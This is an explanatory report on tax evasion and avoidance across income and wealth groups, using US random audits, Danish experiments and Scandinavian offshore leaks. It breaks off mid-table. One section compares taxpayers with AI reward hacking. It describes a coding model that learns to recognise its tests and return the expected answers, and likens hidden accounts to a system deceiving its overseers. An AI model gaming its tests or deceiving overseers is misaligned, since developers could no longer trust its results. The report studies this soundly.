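# Tax avoidance across the income and wealth distribution, and what it implies about more capable AI systems

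## What counts as tax avoidance, and why compare taxpayers with AI systems?

Tax avoidance is lowering one's tax through arrangements that the law permits or does not clearly forbid. Tax evasion is illegally paying less tax than one owes. For 2022, the latest year available, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) projected a "tax gap" of $696 billion between the tax that people and firms owed and the tax that they paid voluntarily and on time. That is about 15 percent of the tax owed, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

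It is much harder to find out who is behind the missing money. Economists rely mainly on random audits of tax returns, customer lists leaked from offshore banks, and the records that tax authorities hold on everybody. Estimates from these sources differ most for the richest 0.01 percent of households. The answer also matters to an argument about artificial intelligence that treats the tax code as an old, well-documented case of clever agents looking for gaps in written rules.

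### Evasion, avoidance and the grey zone

Developed countries tax their residents on income from anywhere in the world. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, note that owning a foreign account, such as a Norwegian's account at a Swiss bank, is legal as long as the owner declares the interest, dividends and capital gains it earns. Leaving this income off the tax return is evasion, and most owners seem to have done it. After a leak exposed the customers of HSBC's Swiss private bank, the Danish and Norwegian authorities investigated and found that 90 to 95 percent of the account holders had not declared the income.

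A taxpayer can avoid tax while declaring everything. Suppose a founder owns her firm's shares through a holding company, which exists only to own other companies. When the firm pays dividends to the holding company, many countries charge little or no further tax. She owes personal income tax only when she pays the money out to herself, so if she lives on a modest salary, the profit can stay inside the company for decades. ProMarket describes an investigation of American billionaires that alleged no illegal conduct, since people in their position can avoid taxes "routinely and legally".

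Some conduct falls between the two because its legality depends on a judgement. American landowners who donate the development rights on their land to a conservation body can take a deduction based on the value of those rights, which depends on what somebody might have built there. In the "syndicated" version, investors buy into a partnership that owns the land and share the deduction. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) cites Treasury figures for 2018 in which the deduction averaged 4.9 times the investment. At the top federal rate of 37 percent, that saves about $1.80 of tax for every dollar invested, so the investor profits even if the land is worthless to him. The IRS regards such schemes as likely abuse. But an inflated appraisal is hard to tell from an optimistic one, and *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* (Hemel, Holtzblatt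 and Rosenthal, 2022) repeats an official description of this kind of valuation as largely a "matter of opinion".

Their other examples are more ordinary. A self-employed man takes a client who is also a friend to dinner, and they talk about both business and holidays. How much of the bill is a business expense? Whether a worker counts as an employee or an independent contractor depends on a 20-factor test, and the IRS itself calls the factors guides.

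### What audit studies count as evasion

In American criminal law, evasion must be wilful. Studies that use audits cannot apply that test, because auditors can see that a number is wrong but seldom know the taxpayer's motive. Guyton and colleagues therefore use "evasion" for both intentional and unintentional noncompliance. Where the law is unclear, they follow the convention in the field and defer to the auditor's recommendation, though they note that some of these taxpayers would argue that their conduct was legal. A plumber who forgot to report a cash job, an heir with a secret account and an investor with a generous appraiser all count toward measured evasion if an auditor catches them.

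The IRS lacks the data to tell how much of the US tax gap is deliberate, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The British tax authority, HMRC, tries to separate the causes, and for 2024–25 it attributed 35 percent of the UK tax gap to failure to take reasonable care, 16 percent to error and 12 percent to evasion. The two gaps cover different things, though. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) includes avoidance and disputes over legal interpretation in the UK gap, whereas the US gap excludes legal avoidance by definition.

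Relying on auditors' judgments also makes the estimates less accurate. Hemel and colleagues report that only 63 percent of the extra tax that examiners recommended in ordinary, non-random audits between 2015 and 2019 survived administrative appeals and abatements. Counting court cases would lower the figure further. The IRS nonetheless assumes in its estimates that examiners never recommend too much, though its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) acknowledges that the final bill may be smaller, particularly for large corporations and higher-income taxpayers. Grey-zone conduct therefore probably makes up a larger share of measured "evasion" at the top of the distribution than in the middle. Auditors also miss some unpaid tax, which biases the estimates in the other direction, and we cannot assume that the two errors cancel out.

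### Ranking people by income or by wealth

To measure whether evasion rises or falls towards the top of the distribution, we first have to decide how to rank people. Ranking them by the income on their tax returns doesn't work, because people who underreport their income can rank lower than they should.

If a man earns $5 million and reports $200,000, a ranking by reported income will place him among well-paid professionals. The group at the very top of that ranking consists of people who declared very high incomes, so the method selects them for honesty. Guyton and colleagues point out that this biases estimates of evasion at the top downwards. Ranking by reported income also distorts the bottom of the distribution. In the American random audits for 2006 to 2013, about 21 percent of all net under-reporting came from people in the lowest group by reported income, but the vast majority of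 it belonged to people who ranked higher once auditors had corrected their returns. GAO found the same pattern among the 1.9 million taxpayers who reported losses or no income in an average year. After an audit, about 37 percent of them moved into a higher income category, some of them much higher.

Researchers usually address this by ranking people by true income, meaning reported income plus the unreported income they can find or estimate. The under-reporting rate is unreported income divided by true income. If auditors find all of the $4.8 million, the man in the example moves into the top group with a rate of 96 percent. If they find none of it, he remains among the professionals with a rate of zero. Re-ranking works only as well as detection does, so Guyton and colleagues ranked the owners of hidden foreign accounts by their income in the year after disclosure, by which time most had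 probably begun to declare it. Auditors' mistaken adjustments can cause a smaller error in the opposite direction, because they raise a taxpayer's rank and also count as evasion at the new rank.

Ranking people by income also gives a different order from ranking them by wealth. The founder with the holding company may own more than almost anybody in the country and still report a middling income, while somebody who sells a family business may have a single year of enormous income. The American study ranks people by income, and Alstadsæter and colleagues rank Scandinavian households by wealth, so the "top 0.01 percent" is a different sort of group in each. The choice can alter the gradient, which is how steeply a rate of evasion or avoidance changes up the distribution. When Guyton and colleagues studied who had disclosed a hidden foreign account, the disclosure rate rose most steeply when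 they ranked people by interest, dividends and capital gains, which they treat as a rough proxy for wealth.

### Why wages are hard to hide

An employee in most rich countries cannot evade much income tax on her salary. Her employer tells the tax authority what it paid her, and usually withholds the tax from her pay. If she reports a lower figure, it will not match her employer's. Economists call it third-party reporting when an employer, bank or broker sends information about a taxpayer's income directly to the authority.

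Misreporting follows the quality of this information closely. The IRS sorts income into four classes, and Guyton and colleagues reproduce its estimates of the share misreported in each:

| What the IRS receives | Main kinds of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial information, with tax withheld | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| Substantial information | Interest and dividends | 7% |
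| Some information | Partnership and S corporation profits, capital gains | 19% |
| Little or no information | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, royalties, farm income | 63% |

An S corporation is a company whose profit is taxed on its owners' returns. S corporations and partnerships are known as pass-through businesses. Later estimates, for 2014 to 2016, put the figure for the bottom row at about 55 percent, according to GAO, while the figure for wages stayed at about 1 percent.

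This matters for the gradient because the mix of income changes as income rises. Among the bottom 99 percent of Americans by income, about 90 percent of market income consists of wages and pensions. In the top 0.01 percent, about two-thirds comes from private businesses, capital gains and other sources on which the IRS receives limited information. Even the information the IRS receives may not be independent. A pass-through business sends each owner and the IRS a statement of the owner's share of the profit, but in 2017 two-thirds of S corporations had a single shareholder, who could largely decide what the statement contained. Foreign accounts were entirely outside this system until 2014, when American law began to require foreign banks to report on their American customers.

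A person at the top therefore has more opportunity to evade than a salaried employee, whatever the talents of either.

### The argument about AI

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement, in which the system produces an output, a test or judge scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score approximates what the developers want but never captures all of it. If they reward a coding system whenever its program passes a set of tests, the system may learn to write programs that recognise those tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem for other inputs.

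This is reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behaviour that maximises the substitute reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes it from the wider category of specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of any objective but misses its point. In reward hacking, the agent targets the reward or the measurement itself. This report uses "exploit" for both, and for what taxpayers do, to mean a way to score well under a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, Congress meant the conservation deduction to protect land, so a syndicate that buys cheap land in order to deduct five times its price is using an exploit.

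*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), citing earlier work by Baker and colleagues, says reward hacking may become more common as more capable models learn more sophisticated exploits. Finding a loophole is a search problem, so a better searcher should find more loopholes, including ones too subtle for the people checking. But a stronger system is also better at the real task, so it should have less need of a shortcut. On one coding benchmark, *SpecBench* (2026), the stronger models did show smaller signs of reward hacking.

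Tax data might help to decide between these expectations, because millions of people of very different means have lived under the same written rules for decades. The argument from taxpayers to AI systems has three steps:

1. Tax avoidance rises towards the top of the income or wealth distribution.
2. It rises because people at the top are better at finding exploits.
3. The same relation between skill and exploits holds for AI systems.

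If all three are true, more capable AI systems should find more and subtler exploits in their objectives.

Showing that avoidance rises with income or wealth requires estimates for every part of the distribution, including the top 0.01 percent, with people ranked by true income or by wealth. Audits miss some concealed income and by design exclude plainly legal avoidance, so the estimates must also draw on leaked records and on measures of the tax people actually pay. The comparison with AI also depends on which conduct produces the rise. Hiding an account from the authorities takes secrecy more than ingenuity, and its nearest parallel in AI would be a system that deceives its overseers. Using a holding company or a conservation syndicate is closer to what people mean by an exploit.

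Even a steep rise in tax avoidance with income would not show that skill leads to more avoidance. Rich people stand to save more from any given scheme, receive more of their income in forms that no third party reports to the tax authority, and can pay advisers. To test the effect of skill, a study would need to compare people with the same income from the same kinds of sources but different measured ability, and check whether the abler ones pay less tax. It would also need to establish whose ability matters. If a lawyer devises a scheme and sells it to a hundred clients, we can learn little about the lawyer's skill from the clients' incomes.

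Applying findings about taxpayers to AI systems requires evidence about AI systems. A stronger model may cheat more often than a weaker one, but the two usually also differ in their training and in several other ways. For that reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in AI evaluation, declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons across models. A sound test would give models of different capability, trained alike, the same tasks and the same access to the scoring code. It would run each model many times, apply a fixed rule for what counts as an exploit, and then close the loophole to see whether the behaviour persists. Testing the prediction that exploits become subtler would take more than this, because the subtlest exploits are the ones that checkers miss. A count of detected reward hacking leaves them out, just as a random audit can miss income hidden in a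 secret bank account.

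## What do random audits find at each income level?

The IRS selects most returns for audit because it expects to find something wrong, so the results do not represent taxpayers in general. In a random audit, the tax authority examines returns drawn by lottery, whether or not they look suspicious. The main American source of random audits is the IRS's National Research Program (NRP). Guyton and colleagues pooled the NRP's audits for tax years 2006 to 2013, which covered 105,167 taxpayers, of whom 12,003 were in the top 1 percent by reported income.

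A proportionate sample of that size would contain only about 1,050 people from the top 1 percent and about ten from the top 0.01 percent. The IRS therefore divides filers into groups and samples the high-income groups at higher rates. Researchers then weight each return by the number of filers it represents, so that the results reflect the whole population. The sample is large enough to give fairly precise estimates for the top 0.01 percent by income, but not for smaller groups within it.

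An NRP examiner reviews the whole individual return, checking it against its supporting schedules, employers' and banks' reports to the IRS, the taxpayer's own records, and measures of how unusual it looks relative to other returns. The examiners in these years followed the standard procedures of the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed. Random selection determines which returns they audit, but it doesn't help them detect more in those returns.

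### The profile by income

Examiners found that taxpayers had under-reported their income by 4.5 percent of true income and over-reported it by 0.5 percent, a net shortfall of 4.0 percent. The table gives the results for selected groups, with incomes in 2012 dollars and people ranked by their income as corrected by the audit.

| Position by income | Average income after audit | Average unreported income found | Under-reporting rate |
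|---|---|---|---|
| 20th to 30th percentile | $12,949 | $676 | 5.2% |
| 50th to 60th percentile | $39,327 | $1,823 | 4.6% |
| 90th to 95th percentile | $143,273 | $5,843 | 4.1% |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | $510,052 | $18,573 | 3.6% |
| 99.9th to 99.95th percentile | $2,326,619 | $51,236 | 2.2% |
| 99.95th to 99.99th percentile | $4,667,940 | $42,437 | 0.9% |
| Top 0.01 percent | $25,220,771 | $149,454 | 0.6% |

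The underreporting rate stays between 3.8 and 5.7 percent from the 20th to the 99th percentile, then falls quickly. The rate for the bottom tenth means little because business losses make that group's total income negative. The average member of the top 0.01 percent had about 80 times as much unreported income as someone just above the middle, but about 640 times as much income.

### Which income people leave out

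The rate of under-reporting varies widely between kinds of income. Sole proprietors, who run a business without a separate company, account for about 5 percent of income and for half of the under-reporting that examiners found.

| Kind of income | Share of all income | Under-reporting rate, everybody | Under-reporting rate, top 1% by income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 72.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Interest | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
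| Dividends | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Capital gains | 5.9% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Partnerships and S corporations | 5.6% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Rent | 0.7% | 48.1% | 7.9% |
| Sole proprietors' profits | 5.3% | 36.7% | 18.7% |

Another 12 percent of the under-reporting came from a residual line on the return, mostly because examiners disallowed business losses carried over from earlier years. These corrections are uncommon but can be very large. People with the largest corrections had typically reported negative incomes, and moved into the top 1 percent once examiners disallowed the losses.

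The top 1 percent receive 43 percent of their income from capital gains, partnerships and S corporations, compared with less than 12 percent for the whole population, and a much smaller share from wages. If they had under-reported each of the seven kinds of income in the table at the same rate as everybody else, they would have left out about 4.7 percent of their income from these sources. Examiners found about 2.0 percent. The mix of income at the top should have raised the rate of under-reporting, so it does not explain why the rate is low. Examiners found less under-reporting of the same kinds of income when the owner was rich, except for wages and interest, where the rates hardly differ.

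### The Danish audit experiment

The American figures suggest that people misreport income that nobody else reports, but people choose their occupations, and those most willing to cheat may prefer to work for themselves. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on the question, which used a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half alone, so the researchers could compare the two groups' returns the next year. That year, the authority also sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

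According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Danes evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and 37 percent of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, which implies an overall evasion rate of about 2 percent. The Danish rate for self-reported income is close to the American rate for sole proprietors, though the two categories do not match exactly.

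The letters had a significant effect on self-reported income, and Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher probability of audit. This suggests that some people comply at least partly because they might be audited, since people who complied purely out of conscience would not have responded to the odds.

The researchers explain the results with a small change to the standard economic model of evasion, which goes back to Allingham and Sandmo in 1972. In that model a taxpayer treats evasion as a gamble. She keeps the tax if she isn't caught, and pays it plus a penalty if she is. If the penalty is half the evaded tax, evasion saves money on average unless the chance of detection is above two in three. Few authorities audit nearly that many people, so the model seems to predict far more evasion than rich countries have. The mismatch largely disappears once the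 chance of detection depends on the kind of income. Detection is close to certain for a salary, but for a decorator's cash job the only risk is the small chance of an audit. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, therefore attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about the very rich, because roughly 21,000 audited filers would include about two from the top 0.01 percent unless the sample leaned heavily towards them. Its general finding would still lead us to expect people at the top to under-report more than employees, given the kinds of income they receive, but the American audits seem to show the opposite.

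### Random audits of S corporations

Part of the explanation is that NRP examiners in these years rarely opened the returns that S corporations and partnerships file themselves. An examiner with the owner's return can check that she copied her share of the profit correctly, but if the firm overstated its costs, the error is on the firm's return. Examiners found 14.5 percent of taxpayers with income from such businesses under-reporting it, against about 60 percent of sole proprietors. They traced the problem to the firm's own return for only 3.8 percent, and the firms they did examine were usually small and simple.

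For tax years 2003 and 2004, however, the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 returns filed by S corporations themselves, with large firms over-represented and weights to correct for this. Guyton and colleagues estimate from these audits that S corporations under-reported 19.5 percent of their true net income, roughly four times the rate that the audits of individuals had detected for partnerships and S corporations together.

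Over-reported deductions account for 69 percent of the missing income and unreported sales for 26 percent. Firms left out sales worth only about 0.3 percent of their turnover. But a firm in this sample with sales of $1 million has a true profit of about $63,000, so leaving out about $3,000 of sales hides 5 percent of its profit. The estimate excludes a common correction for owners who work in their own firms and avoid some payroll taxes by paying themselves a low salary and taking the rest as profit. This correction moves income from profit to wages without changing the total.

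By linking the firms to their owners, the researchers could also see how the rate changes with the owner's income. Among firms with a single owner it ran as follows:

| Owner's position by income | Share of the firm's net income under-reported |
|---|---|
| 90th to 95th percentile | 40.0% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 29.1% |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 28.1% |
| 99.5th to 99.9th percentile | 17.2% |
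| Top 0.1 percent | 5.4% |

The rate also falls to between 5 and 6 percent at the top for firms with two owners, and to just under 4 percent for firms with more than two. The top 1 percent of owners received 79 percent of the profit that S corporations reported, but only 51 percent of the unreported profit that examiners found.

It isn't clear how much of this drop is real. The small S corporations of very rich people often collect side income such as speaking fees, which the payer may report to the IRS, so there may be less to find. The ranking also exaggerates the decline somewhat, because the researchers could not see what these owners had left off their personal returns, and some of them probably belonged higher in the ranking. The results for large firms are harder to interpret because the division that audits small businesses also examined these firms, and a chain of car dealerships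 takes far more work to audit than one shop. Owners of large firms may have been honest, or the examiners may have missed unreported income. Guyton and colleagues treat the low figure with caution, partly because records of particular tax schemes show high participation among these owners.

Random audits cover partnerships even less well. The IRS last audited a random sample of them for 1982, when the tax law was quite different, and estimated that they under-reported 26 percent of their income.

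### Estimating what the auditors missed

The figures so far include only what examiners found. Official estimates of the tax gap add an allowance for what examiners missed. IRS researchers calculate this allowance by detection-controlled estimation (DCE), a method Feinstein introduced in 1991 that compares strict auditors with lenient ones.

Suppose two examiners receive similar piles of returns. One finds an average of $1,000 of unreported income per return and the other finds $400. If the piles really are alike, the difference must come from the examiners. If the stricter examiner also misses nothing, the other has overlooked $600 per return. Together they found an average of $700 per return when $1,000 was there, so the true total is about 1.4 times what they detected. The IRS makes this kind of adjustment with a statistical model that covers many examiners at once and treats different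 kinds of income separately. It then calculates what the whole sample would have yielded if the best examiners had audited every return.

The method assumes that the IRS assigns examiners to returns more or less at random and that some examiners detect everything. If managers send the most experienced examiners to the most suspicious returns, those examiners will find more because there is more to find, and the model will overstate what the others missed. If even the best examiners overlook a fifth of the unreported income, the corrected total will be too low, because the method relies on differences between examiners and cannot recover income that none of them could have found. Guyton and colleagues therefore describe the result as evasion that is "detectable but undetected".

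The correction is larger than the figure it corrects. For 2008 to 2013, examiners detected under-reporting of 3.8 percent of true income and DCE added 6.9 percent, for a total of 10.7 percent. That is about $975 billion of income a year and $300 billion of unpaid tax, in 2012 dollars. The official IRS study for 2011 to 2013, which uses the same method, gives $290 billion. (The later IRS projection of $696 billion for 2022 is not comparable, since it covers firms as well as people, and late payment as well as under-reporting.)

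DCE raises the estimated rate to about 60 percent for sole proprietors, from 5 to 15 percent for partnerships and S corporations, and from 5.5 to 23 percent for capital gains. Wages remain below 1 percent. These figures depend a good deal on how the modellers group income. An older version of the method, which treated capital gains as well-documented income like dividends, gave a total of about 14 percent and only 13 percent for capital gains.

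### Where in the distribution the missed income belongs

DCE was built to produce a national total, so the several researchers who have tried to determine whether the rich or the middle class hold the missing income have had to add an assumption.

Johns and Slemrod made the first attempt in 2010, using random audits for 2001. They multiplied every dollar examiners found by a factor that depended on the type of income and the class of taxpayer. Somebody caught hiding $10,000 might count as hiding $30,000, while somebody whose audit was clean still counted as hiding nothing. Johns and Slemrod acknowledged that this is not realistic for individuals. The method also moves people with large detected amounts up the income ranking, because it adds large amounts to their income. With this method, the under-reporting rate rises steadily until about the 99th percentile, then drops sharply within the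 top 1 percent. DeBacker and colleagues (2020) applied the method to later audits and got similar results.

The official study for 2011 to 2013 replaced the multipliers with a simulation. For each kind of income, the model uses the tax return to estimate the probability that some went unreported and the typical amount if so. A random draw then determines whether the taxpayer counts as an under-reporter. This is an improvement because it assigns unreported income to many people whose audits found none. But every under-reporter is assigned an amount typical for their return, so few people have omissions large enough to move them to the top of the ranking. Much of the unreported income ends up between the middle and the 90th percentile.

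Guyton and colleagues show how much depends on this choice by allocating the same national total in three simpler ways. If undetected income is distributed like detected unreported income, the top 1 percent account for 12 percent of all unreported income. If each type of undetected income is distributed like that type of income overall, so that people who receive a fifth of all capital gains also have a fifth of the undetected ones, the share is about 24 percent. Treating all business income as a single category, assuming that partnerships hide as much as sole proprietors do, raises the share to 33 percent. The audit data are not enough to determine which of these allocations is right.

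### What the audits alone suggest about the rich

Random audits alone would probably suggest that the very rich are the most honest taxpayers in America, at least among people with more than negligible income. With the income found by the audits included, the top 1 percent by income receive 19.8 percent of all income but account for 11.4 percent of the unreported income that examiners found. The top 0.01 percent receive 4.1 percent of income and account for 0.6 percent of the unreported income found. The top 1 percent's share of reported income was 20.3 percent, so adding the detected income makes the country look slightly more equal. The Johns and Slemrod correction raises underreporting rates considerably, but they still fall at the very top.

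If the people with the most money and the best advice really did cheat least, the argument from taxpayers to AI systems would fail at its first step for evasion. They plausibly do, because the IRS audits the very rich far more often than other people, which might keep them careful, and they have more lawful ways to reduce their tax.

Guyton and colleagues found almost the same profile in the audits as DeBacker and colleagues, but they interpret it differently. They think examiners missed rich people's evasion because it is harder to detect. The audits cannot settle this disagreement, because an honest return and one with well-hidden evasion both look clean. But the examinations were less thorough at the top. NRP examiners comprehensively checked almost all the taxable income of the bottom 99 percent, while at the very top, up to half of taxable income passed through businesses whose own returns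 they usually did not examine. Foreign banks did not yet report to the IRS in these years, so an examiner who suspected a hidden account had little to check the return against.

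## What do leaked offshore records show about the very rich?

Leaked records let researchers start with an offshore bank's customers and check the tax returns they filed, whereas an auditor starts with a return and looks for what is missing. Alstadsæter and colleagues did this for Norway, Sweden and Denmark, working with the three countries' tax authorities, which hold income and wealth records for every household. They combined the customer files of HSBC's private bank in Switzerland, the names of shell-company owners in the Panama Papers, and data on households that admitted to hidden assets in tax amnesties. They rank households by wealth throughout.

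### The HSBC files

In 2007 Hervé Falciani, a systems engineer at the bank, copied the complete internal records of its 30,412 clients. In 2008 he gave them to the French government, which shared them with other countries. The bank managed $118.4 billion at the time, about 4.4 percent of all foreign wealth in Swiss banks and 2.1 percent of the world's estimated offshore wealth.

Offshore customers often hold an account through a shell company, which has no business of its own and whose name appears in place of the owner's. Rules against money laundering required HSBC to record the real owner anyway, and it seems to have complied. The Scandinavian authorities could therefore find a matching person in their records for about 90 percent of the accounts with a possible Scandinavian connection. The researchers then merged joint accounts and removed people who claimed to live abroad and Norwegians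 who had declared their accounts, which left 520 households.

Ideally, a study of hidden wealth would use a random sample of evaders. Alstadsæter and colleagues argue that the leak comes close because Falciani took every customer's records, so the sample didn't depend on whom the authorities investigated or who came forward. But he took them from only one bank, so the argument also requires HSBC's customers to resemble those of other offshore banks. They do by country, since across 134 countries, each country's share of the wealth at HSBC was close to its share of the wealth in all Swiss banks. Scandinavians, for example, held about 1 percent of both.

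Whether HSBC's clients were as rich as other banks' clients matters more for the gradient, but the evidence on it is thinner. The researchers found no sign that HSBC courted richer people than its competitors did. The bank advertised in most of the world's airports, so they think its clients may even have been less wealthy than those of more discreet banks.

Between 90 and 95 percent of the Danish and Norwegian account holders had not declared the income from their accounts. In Norway, which taxes wealth, they had not declared the wealth either. These people were hard to prosecute. A leaked file is generally not enough to prove in court that an account exists, and in many Danish cases neither the taxpayer nor the Swiss authorities cooperated, so the tax authority had to drop those cases.

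Alstadsæter and colleagues therefore count an undeclared account as evasion whether or not a conviction followed, much as audit studies rely on the examiner's judgement. Counting only convictions would have made evasion look more concentrated among the rich than it is, because authorities have good reason to pursue the largest cases. The share of undeclared accounts was also high outside HSBC and among non-Scandinavians. Two US Senate reports found that 85 to 95 percent of American-owned accounts at UBS and Credit Suisse were undeclared in 2007 and 2008.

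### The Panama Papers and the amnesties

The Panama Papers came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that created shell companies for clients around the world. In 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the names and addresses of owners of companies the firm had set up over two decades. The researchers matched these names to wealth records in Norway and Sweden, but not Denmark, and found 165 households. They could not trace owners who held their company through a second shell created by another agent.

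Shell companies like those in the Panama Papers have legal uses, and the authorities were still investigating the Scandinavian owners when the study appeared, so we don't know how many of the 165 households owed any tax. The leak is good evidence of who uses offshore companies but not of how much tax they evade, and Alstadsæter and colleagues leave it out of their estimate of evaded tax.

There is no such doubt about people who used an amnesty. Alstadsæter and colleagues explain that Norwegians and Swedes who came forward voluntarily paid up to ten years of back taxes but no penalty. In all, 1,422 Norwegian and 6,811 Swedish households came forward, and the numbers rose in 2009, when the G20 countries forced tax havens to answer requests for bank information.

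Amnesty data can mislead because participants select themselves. Someone with a modest inherited account might be frightened into coming forward by the news from the G20, while the owner of a chain of shell companies and trusts might expect to stay hidden. Or the richest might be more frightened because they expected closer scrutiny. Alstadsæter and colleagues tested this by comparing the amnesty with the HSBC leak. Households between the 95th and 99.5th percentiles were about 33 times as likely to use an amnesty as to appear in the leaked files. The ratio was about 20 in the top 0.1 percent, so the richest evaders came forward somewhat less readily.

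Most evaders of any kind probably did not come forward. The Scandinavian authorities did not receive the HSBC list until 2015, so its customers were free to use the amnesties before then. Yet only about 50 amnesty households disclosed an HSBC account, while some 340 Norwegian and Swedish households in the leak did not use an amnesty, so only about one in eight came forward. The share of rich households that used an amnesty is therefore a lower bound on the share that had hidden something.

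### Who hides assets, and how much

Scandinavia suits this kind of study because banks, funds and insurers report the value of their clients' holdings to the authorities each year, and land registries record property. The researchers valued housing at market prices, added pensions, and estimated the value of private firms from their profits and dividends. They pooled the three countries into one distribution of 10.6 million households. Households in the top 0.01 percent had net wealth of more than $44.5 million in 2006.

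HSBC clients are ranked by their total wealth, including what they had hidden at the bank. This moves evaders up the ranking, but the pattern is similar without the hidden money. The table shows the share of each group that appears in each source, and the share of their wealth that evaders had hidden.

| Position by wealth | Undeclared HSBC account | Mossack Fonseca company | Used an amnesty | Evaders' wealth hidden at HSBC | Evaders' wealth disclosed in amnesty |
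|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th to 99th percentile | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 39% | 27% |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 0.07% | 0.04% | 2.8% | 42% | 31% |
| 99.5th to 99.9th percentile | 0.19% | 0.04% | 4.3% | 47% | 31% |
| 99.9th to 99.95th percentile | 0.38% | 0.16% | 8.2% | 36% | 31% |
| 99.95th to 99.99th percentile | 0.66% | 0.17% | 11.5% | 37% | 33% |
| Top 0.01 percent | 0.94% | 1.19% | 13.8% | 39% | 26% |

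The chance of hiding assets keeps rising with wealth within the top 1 percent. A household in the top 0.01 percent was about 13 times as likely to have an undeclared HSBC account as one in the bottom half of the top 1 percent, where households had between $2 million and $3 million each. These rates are high for one bank in one tax haven.

The top 0.01 percent contained only about 1,060 households in the three countries, so the HSBC figure of 0.94 percent represents about ten of them. The Panama Papers figure of 1.19 percent represents about nine households. With so few, the researchers cannot rule out that the top 0.01 percent used HSBC no more than the rest of the top 0.1 percent did. The amnesty figure is more reliable because it represents about 100 households. When the researchers pool the amnesty and HSBC samples, 14.8 percent of the top 0.01 percent had hidden assets, against 11.8 percent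 of the group just below, a statistically significant difference.

The chance of owning a Mossack Fonseca company was below 0.2 percent in every group except the top 0.01 percent, where it was 1.19 percent, whereas the chance of having an HSBC account rose more gradually with wealth. Alstadsæter and colleagues suggest that using a shell company is more sophisticated than opening an account in one's own name, and that the wealthiest evaders more often do both. This is the closest thing in the leaks to evidence that wealthier people hide assets in more sophisticated ways, but it rests on nine households and on companies that may have been legal.

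The share of wealth that evaders hide doesn't rise with wealth. HSBC customers with known balances kept around 40 percent of their wealth at the bank, whether they were moderately or extremely rich. Amnesty participants had hidden a little under a third, again with no trend. The most aggressive evaders may have stayed out of the amnesties, which would explain the lower figure. Offshore evasion therefore rises with wealth mostly because more people hide assets, and hardly at all because each evader hides a larger share.

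This counts somewhat against the idea that richer evaders are simply better at concealment, but it doesn't refute it, because a skilful evader may choose to leave plenty of wealth visible. The 40 percent figure also has a wide margin of error in the top group and counts only money at HSBC, so a client with another secret account elsewhere would have hidden more.

Since the richest own more and are more likely to hide some of it, hidden wealth is far more concentrated than wealth in general. The top 0.01 percent owned about 5 percent of recorded wealth, but 55 percent of the hidden wealth at HSBC and 48 percent of the wealth disclosed in the amnesties.

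### How the 25 percent estimate works

HSBC's Swiss bank held only about 2 percent of the world's offshore wealth, so estimating all the tax that Scandinavians evaded offshore requires scaling up from its records. Alstadsæter and colleagues do this in five steps, and readers can follow the calculation for the top 0.01 percent using the published figures.

1. **Total offshore wealth.** Zucman had estimated earlier that households held $5.6 trillion in tax havens in 2007. Several havens publish the home countries of their banks' depositors, and on this basis the researchers assign $51 billion to Scandinavians, or 1.6 percent of their wealth.
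2. **Share undeclared.** They assume 90 percent, in line with the HSBC investigations, which leaves $45.9 billion of hidden wealth.
3. **Distribution.** They give the top 0.01 percent a share of 51.6 percent, the average of the HSBC and amnesty samples. That is $23.7 billion, or about $22 million per household.
4. **Return.** They assume that hidden assets earn a taxable 4.5 percent a year, which makes $1.07 billion of undeclared income.
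5. **Tax.** The average rate on this income for the group, counting wealth taxes as well as income taxes, was 49 percent. The evaded tax comes to about $520 million a year.

The group evaded an estimated 25 percent of the tax it owed, which implies that it owed about $2.1 billion and paid about $1.6 billion. For Scandinavians as a whole, offshore evasion came to only 0.6 percent of the tax they owed.

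The evasion rate at the top is so high partly because people there get most of their income from their wealth. Someone with $50 million who hides 40 percent of it also hides roughly 40 percent of her income. A surgeon who hides the same share of his savings still pays tax on his salary.

A quicker calculation serves as a check. About 1 percent of the top group hid money at HSBC. If HSBC accounted for 2 percent of offshore evasion and every evader used a single bank, about half of the group hid assets. If those evaders each hid 40 percent of their wealth, the group as a whole hid 20 percent of its wealth. The evaded share of tax is somewhat higher than 20 percent because the calculation assumes a better return on hidden assets than the roughly 3.5 percent that rich Scandinavians reported on declared ones.

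An evasion rate of one in two is far higher than the 14 percent who used an amnesty. The leaked files cannot show whether evaders spread their money over several banks. If they did, there were fewer evaders and each hid more.

### Which input matters most

The five inputs multiply together, so a 10 percent error in any of them changes the estimate of evaded tax by 10 percent. The inputs with the largest plausible errors therefore matter most. The table changes one input at a time and holds the tax the group actually paid at $1.57 billion.

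| Input | Benchmark | Alternative | Share of owed tax evaded by the top 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandinavians' offshore wealth | $51 billion | $21.5 billion (Swiss banks only) | 12% |
| | | $105 billion (same share of wealth as the world average) | about 40% |
| Return on hidden assets | 4.5% | 3.5% | 21% |
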